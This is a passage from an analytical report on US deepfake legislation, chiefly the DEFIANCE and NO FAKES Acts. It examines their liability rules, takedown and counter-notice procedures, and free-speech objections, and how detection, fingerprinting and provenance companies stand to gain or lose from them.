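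OpenAI's Chris Lehane called DEFIANCE "smart legislation" and said it would hold people to account. The bill suits an AI company fairly well, because it targets people who knowingly make or share fakes and does not require AI developers to block sexual images. It might still apply to a developer in an extreme case. The bill doesn't specify whether the operator of an image generator "produced" a picture that a user requested, and a victim might argue that an operator who knew about widespread abuse had recklessly ignored the lack of consent.

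The sponsors' 2026 list also omits some past supporters of DEFIANCE. In *DEFIANCE Act endorsements surge to 86 amidst industry letters to Congress* (2024), the SVPA counted 86 endorsers of the previous version and highlighted four recent additions, including Snap and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). Neither Snap nor SIIA is on the 2026 list. None of the four additions is a specialist company, though the other 82 endorsers could include one.

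Reality Defender is on neither sponsors' list, but its chief executive publicly welcomed both bills, making it the best example of why absence from the lists is weak evidence of a company's position. After the Senate passed the first version of DEFIANCE in July 2024, Colman wrote in *The DEFIANCE Act and Combatting Nonconsensual Deepfakes* that he hoped the House would follow, and he described TAKE IT DOWN as a complementary bill. He wrote that the company championed "any and all serious efforts" against malicious deepfakes and looked forward to seeing the laws enforced.

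### Reality Defender's case for checking uploads

By October 2026 Colman was putting more emphasis on what DEFIANCE would not fix. In an updated post he argued that a lawsuit comes after the harm, and that a judgment can compensate a victim but cannot retrieve every copy of a picture. He added that many people who make these fakes use anonymous accounts. A subpoena may reveal the account without revealing its owner, and then "the right to sue exists only on paper". He proposed that platforms check files on upload, before anyone else sees them.

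He is right about the delay, and the argument also applies to TAKE IT DOWN. The 48 hours begin only when the victim sends a request, so she must already have found the picture. Hilton said more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Nobody could easily find and report that many files, even with a team of assistants.

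An upload check could have stopped the classmate's picture if the detector recognised it as AI-made and the platform then blocked it or held it for review. But the law depends on consent, which a detector can't determine from the file. An adult performer might use AI to edit her own pictures, or an artist might generate a nude of a person who doesn't exist, and those files could look just as synthetic as the classmate's picture. The detector would also let through a genuine intimate video leaked by a former partner, as first happened to Hilton at 19.

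A deepfake detector is much more useful to a platform that allows pornography than to one that bans nudity. A platform that bans nudity can block the student's picture with software that recognises naked bodies, without establishing that AI made it. A platform that allows pornography could use a detector to identify AI-made sexual images of real-looking people, then ask each uploader to show that the person agreed. That would be a sensible use of detection, but it would depend heavily on the uploader's evidence of consent.

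False alarms would be a serious problem if a platform blocked everything its detector flagged. If 1,000 of every million uploads were sexual deepfakes, and the detector correctly classified 95% of both the deepfakes and everything else, it would catch 950 deepfakes and wrongly flag 49,950 other files. Fewer than one in fifty flagged files would be a sexual deepfake. Checking only images that contain nudity would raise that share considerably, but reviewers would still have to judge consent.

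Colman saw a weakness in lawsuits because people often share these fakes on decentralised or encrypted platforms, where investigators struggle to trace them. Upload checks have the same weakness, since those platforms are the least likely to install a commercial detector or the least able to use one. The classmate, for example, could still send the picture to his friend through an encrypted app.

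Fingerprinting handles consent better than detection does, because a victim who submits a fingerprint has told the platform that she objects. But she must have the picture before she can fingerprint it. A platform could use fingerprints to block pictures that victims have already reported and detectors to flag new ones for review. This would protect victims better than either method alone, and Reality Defender could still sell its detectors.

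In his post, Colman also recommends RealScan, his company's tool for analysing suspicious files. His commercial interest may explain why he says so little about consent or false alarms. He wants the burden to "sit with platforms, not survivors". SIIA's *Federal Legislation on Intimate Image Deepfakes* (2024), a paper from technology trade groups, also favoured platform investment in better detection, but argued that keeping platforms' Section 230 protection would encourage it. Neither TAKE IT DOWN nor DEFIANCE requires platforms to check uploads for deepfakes. Colman called for laws to enforce detection in his 2024 testimony, but he didn't ask Congress to add that duty in the October post. He instead told platforms' safety teams that they did not need to wait for the House.

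## Rights over voice and likeness: the NO FAKES Act

The TAKE IT DOWN and DEFIANCE Acts deal only with intimate images, so neither would help a singer whose face and voice are copied to promote an investment scheme. The NO FAKES Act would help by giving every person a federal property right over digital replicas of themselves and letting them demand the removal of any they didn't approve.

Legislators circulated a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act in 2023 and introduced bills in 2024 and 2025 before the current version, according to the law firm Manatt's alert *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Judiciary Committee then amended the current bill and reported it on 24 June. That text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), now awaits a Senate vote.

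### The right and who could be sued

The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, "highly realistic" computer-generated voice or likeness that people can readily identify as a particular individual's. It must appear in something the person never recorded, or in a real recording altered enough to change its fundamental character. The singer's clip would qualify, but a cartoon of the singer probably would not.

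The singer could license the right but not sell it. Each licence would have to be in writing, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years. Union agreements that cover digital replicas would be exempt from these rules. The singer's heirs would hold the right for ten years after the singer's death. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they kept making authorised public use of the singer's voice or likeness.

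Under the NO FAKES Act, anyone who knowingly makes a replica available to the public without permission would be liable. If the replica is of a singer, the singer could sue, and so could a record company that has the singer under an exclusive contract. Unlike DEFIANCE, the bill would not apply to someone who made a clip and never shared it.

The company behind the video generator would probably not be liable, because the bill makes toolmakers liable only for products that they design mainly to copy specific people without permission, that have little other commercial use, or that they promote for that purpose. An app sold as an unauthorised clone of one singer's voice could be covered, but a general-purpose generator would not. This makes the bill much easier for an AI developer such as OpenAI to support.

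Platforms would lose some of their Section 230 protection, because it doesn't cover intellectual property claims and NO FAKES would count as an intellectual property law. The singer could therefore sue a platform that left the clip up after a valid notice. In return, the bill offers platforms a safe harbour from liability if they follow its takedown procedure.

### Removing the clip and its copies

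The singer or an agent would send the platform a signed notice identifying the clip and its location. The notice would also have to state a good-faith belief that the singer did not authorise the clip and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. The platform would then have to remove the clip "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", a looser deadline than TAKE IT DOWN's 48 hours. It would also have to tell the singer and the uploader about the removal.

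Large video and social media platforms would in practice have to use fingerprints to keep copies from returning. To qualify for the bill's safe harbour, services that mainly show the public what their users upload would have to remove later uploads that match a clip's fingerprint once they have processed a notice about it. Few large platforms would choose to give up the safe harbour. Apart from this matching, platforms would have no general duty to monitor for replicas. Some music services would have a similar duty to match recordings that users upload. Search engines and cloud storage services would only have to deal with the particular item or link in the notice.

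The bill would give platforms a reason to buy matching software, though the companies that sell it might gain less business than they hope. Each platform could choose its own technique, and the bill's definition of a fingerprint includes a cryptographic hash, which takes very little computation but changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. Soft fingerprints would handle such changes better, but the definition requires it to be "effectively certain" that a fingerprint will not match different material, so a seller would have to show that its product almost never makes a false match.

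Matching would also leave plenty of work for likeness-monitoring companies. Copies already online when the platform processed the notice would need their own notices, and so would a second fake of the same singer. Vermillio and Loti AI look for such material, and the bill would let them send notices for clients if they swore that they had the authority.

Monitoring companies that send notices would also take on a new legal risk. Anyone who sends a notice without considering in good faith whether an exception applies would be treated as having knowingly lied, and would owe at least $25,000 per notice to the people it harmed. A company that sent thousands of automated notices without checking for parody could owe large sums.

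Detection companies could have a smaller opportunity under the bill. Unlike TAKE IT DOWN, NO FAKES covers only fakes, so a platform may need to decide whether a disputed clip of a singer is genuine. If the platform reasonably but wrongly concluded that the clip was not a replica, it would owe the singer only actual damages. A result from Reality Defender's or Pindrop's software might help the platform show that its conclusion was reasonable.

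A liable platform would owe $25,000 for each work containing an unauthorised replica if it had made a good-faith effort to set up the bill's procedures. Without that effort, it would owe $5,000 for every display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work, a ceiling it would reach after 150 displays. The fraudster, as an individual, would owe $5,000. In each case the singer could instead claim actual losses plus the defendant's profits if that came to more, and a court could add punitive damages for wilful violations.

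The singer could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to hand over any information it has that identifies the fraudster. The platform may have little if the account was anonymous, the same weakness Colman saw in lawsuits over sexual deepfakes.

### Why a label would be no defence

The singer could still sue even if the fraudster's generator had attached a Content Credential and the platform had displayed it beneath the clip. Under the bill, neither disclosing that a replica was made with AI nor stating that the person did not authorise it is a defence.

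The NO FAKES Act protects people's rights over their voice and likeness. A label can stop viewers from being fooled, but a singer whose voice is copied also objects to its use without permission or payment. A fake duet could compete with the singer's own recordings even if everybody knew it was fake.

Under the clause, Truepic or Adobe could not tell customers that attaching a provenance record would make an unauthorised replica lawful. The bill also doesn't require anyone to attach one. NO FAKES would therefore help provenance companies much less than the COPIED Act would.

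Provenance records could still be useful as evidence. A record signed by a camera could help show that a disputed video is a real recording and so falls outside the bill. A studio could attach a signed record to a licensed replica, which might help a platform reject a mistaken complaint. A documentary maker relying on the bill's exception for documentaries might use a label as evidence that viewers were not misled, because the exception generally doesn't cover a replica that creates a false impression of being authentic.

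### Which companies backed it

Vermillio and Hive are the only specialist companies on the sponsors' endorsement lists. Senator Amy Klobuchar's office listed both in April 2025, alongside IBM, OpenAI and YouTube. When the sponsors introduced the revised bill on 20 May 2026, all five appeared again in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. That list had 37 names, including TikTok, which was not on the 2025 list.

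The list that Sen. Marsha Blackburn published on 18 June, the day of the committee vote, added only BMI, a music-licensing organisation. It came too early to show whether any company reconsidered after studying the amended text.

Vermillio was the bill's most explicit supporter, but it did not say which provisions it had advised on or whether the sponsors had taken its advice. In the May release its chief executive, Dan Neely, praised the bill for "putting people, not platforms, in control". Vermillio also said the bill would make people liable for creating unauthorised replicas and would recognise property rights in a person's name. The 2026 text is narrower, since it imposes liability only if someone makes the replica public and protects only voice and visual likeness.

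Vermillio has a business interest in the right, which would make takedown requests harder for platforms to ignore and give its clients something to license. The company markets its TraceID product to AI developers as well as to people who want protection, and its post calls for "control, consent, credit, and compensation".

Hive's chief executive, Kevin Guo, gave a more practical reason in May, saying the updated bill made progress by "aligning with how platforms actually operate". Hive sells moderation tools to platforms, so it has an interest in rules its customers can follow, and those customers might buy more of its software to comply. Guo did not say which changes he meant, and he did not mention fingerprints.

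Among the larger companies, YouTube has the most at stake because it would have to handle the notices. Its vice president for public policy, Leslie Miller, called the revised version "a stronger bill". OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company was "all in", and IBM's Mike Harney said the bill would protect people from unauthorised AI replication. In their statements, none of the three discussed the cost of complying or the risk of removing lawful clips.

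Adobe, Microsoft, Intel, Truepic, Reality Defender, Pindrop, Digimarc, Verance and Loti AI are not on the June 2026 list, although Loti AI's founder had welcomed the bill. The others may have had less reason to get involved. Truepic, Digimarc and Verance sell ways of marking files, which the bill doesn't require, and Pindrop's main customers are call centres.

The May release also shows that a company could praise the bill without endorsing it. It quotes Spotify and the Digital Media Association, which represents music streaming services, but lists neither as an endorser. Spotify appreciated the sponsors' improvements but said there was "still work to do", and the association said some issues were unresolved. The release has no similar statement from any of the nine absent companies.

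### Parody, satire and the blocked vote

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thinks the bill would suppress a great deal of lawful speech. In June 2026 EFF signed a coalition letter urging the Judiciary Committee not to advance the bill as written. The group warned of a "heckler's veto", in which someone who dislikes a lawful clip can get it taken down by complaining, because the platform has an incentive to remove it before checking whether the complaint is valid.

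The bill's damages make that worry credible. NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected that the gap between $25,000 and $750,000 would push platforms to remove too much. Even the lower figure could have that effect. A platform would pay nothing under the bill for removing a lawful parody, but even a careful platform could owe $25,000 for leaving up a clip that a court later found unlawful. The reduced damages for reasonable mistakes would not help much, because they apply when a platform wrongly decides that a clip is not a replica, but not when it knows the clip is a replica and wrongly decides that it is satire.

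The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses, but none of these exceptions protects a sexually explicit replica. In a post that Techdirt republished as *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed*, EFF criticized the 2025 version, arguing that such exceptions were "cold comfort" to people who can't afford a court case. EFF also complained that copyright filters often confuse similar recordings and ignore context.

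The requirement for near-certain matches should prevent many mistaken ones, but it doesn't account for context. If a fact-checker reposted the singer's fake clip with a warning written above it, the news exception could well make that post lawful. The video would still match the fingerprint, though, and the platform would have to take it down to be sure of keeping its safe harbour.

Some criticisms fit the bill's current text less well. In a July 2025 letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) objected that people sending notices had to consider only whether a clip was a digital replica, which could include replicas used in satire. The 2026 text also requires them to consider the exceptions, and penalises them if they don't. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) describes the bill as creating a property right in someone's look, voice and "general style", but the bill covers only realistic,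 identifiable copies of a person's voice or appearance, so a singer could not use it to stop someone else from singing in the same style.

The sponsors' main concession to critics is the new counter-notice, which lets an uploader contest a removal but would be hard to use. A satirist would have to sign it in front of a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why the clip was lawful, and give a name, address and telephone number that the platform would pass on to the complainant. The platform would have to wait at least 14 days before restoring the clip, could not restore it if the complainant had sued, and could choose to leave it down in any case. A joke about an election or a news story could be stale by then, and an anonymous satirist may prefer to lose the clip rather than be identified. NetChoice called the system "unworkable", and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged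 in July that the latest versions of the bill had made only minor changes.

Senator Ted Cruz voted for the bill in committee, although James noted that he and fellow Republicans Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns there. On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected on free-speech grounds, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. He questioned whether the bill might apply to satire from sites like The Onion, or to AI-made images of the kind President Trump shares, but said he was happy to work with Blackburn.

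Blackburn replied that the bill would not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", pointing to its hearings and committee work, but that scrutiny doesn't settle Cruz's question. The satire exception is a better reply, and The Onion would probably win in court. However, the exception covers only "bona fide" satire that is "consistent with the public interest", and a platform would have to guess how a judge would interpret those words.

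Politics may also have played a part. Raw Story described a long-running feud between Cruz and Blackburn over AI regulation, including a failed attempt to combine NO FAKES with children's online safety measures and limits on state AI laws.

Vermillio and Hive both mentioned free expression when they endorsed the bill in May, before EFF's June letter and Cruz's objection. Neely said the law should "preserve free expression", and Guo thought it left room for "legitimate use". Neither explained how a platform should separate satire from impersonation. Their products would not make that distinction, so a person would still have to decide whether a clip of the singer was a joke.
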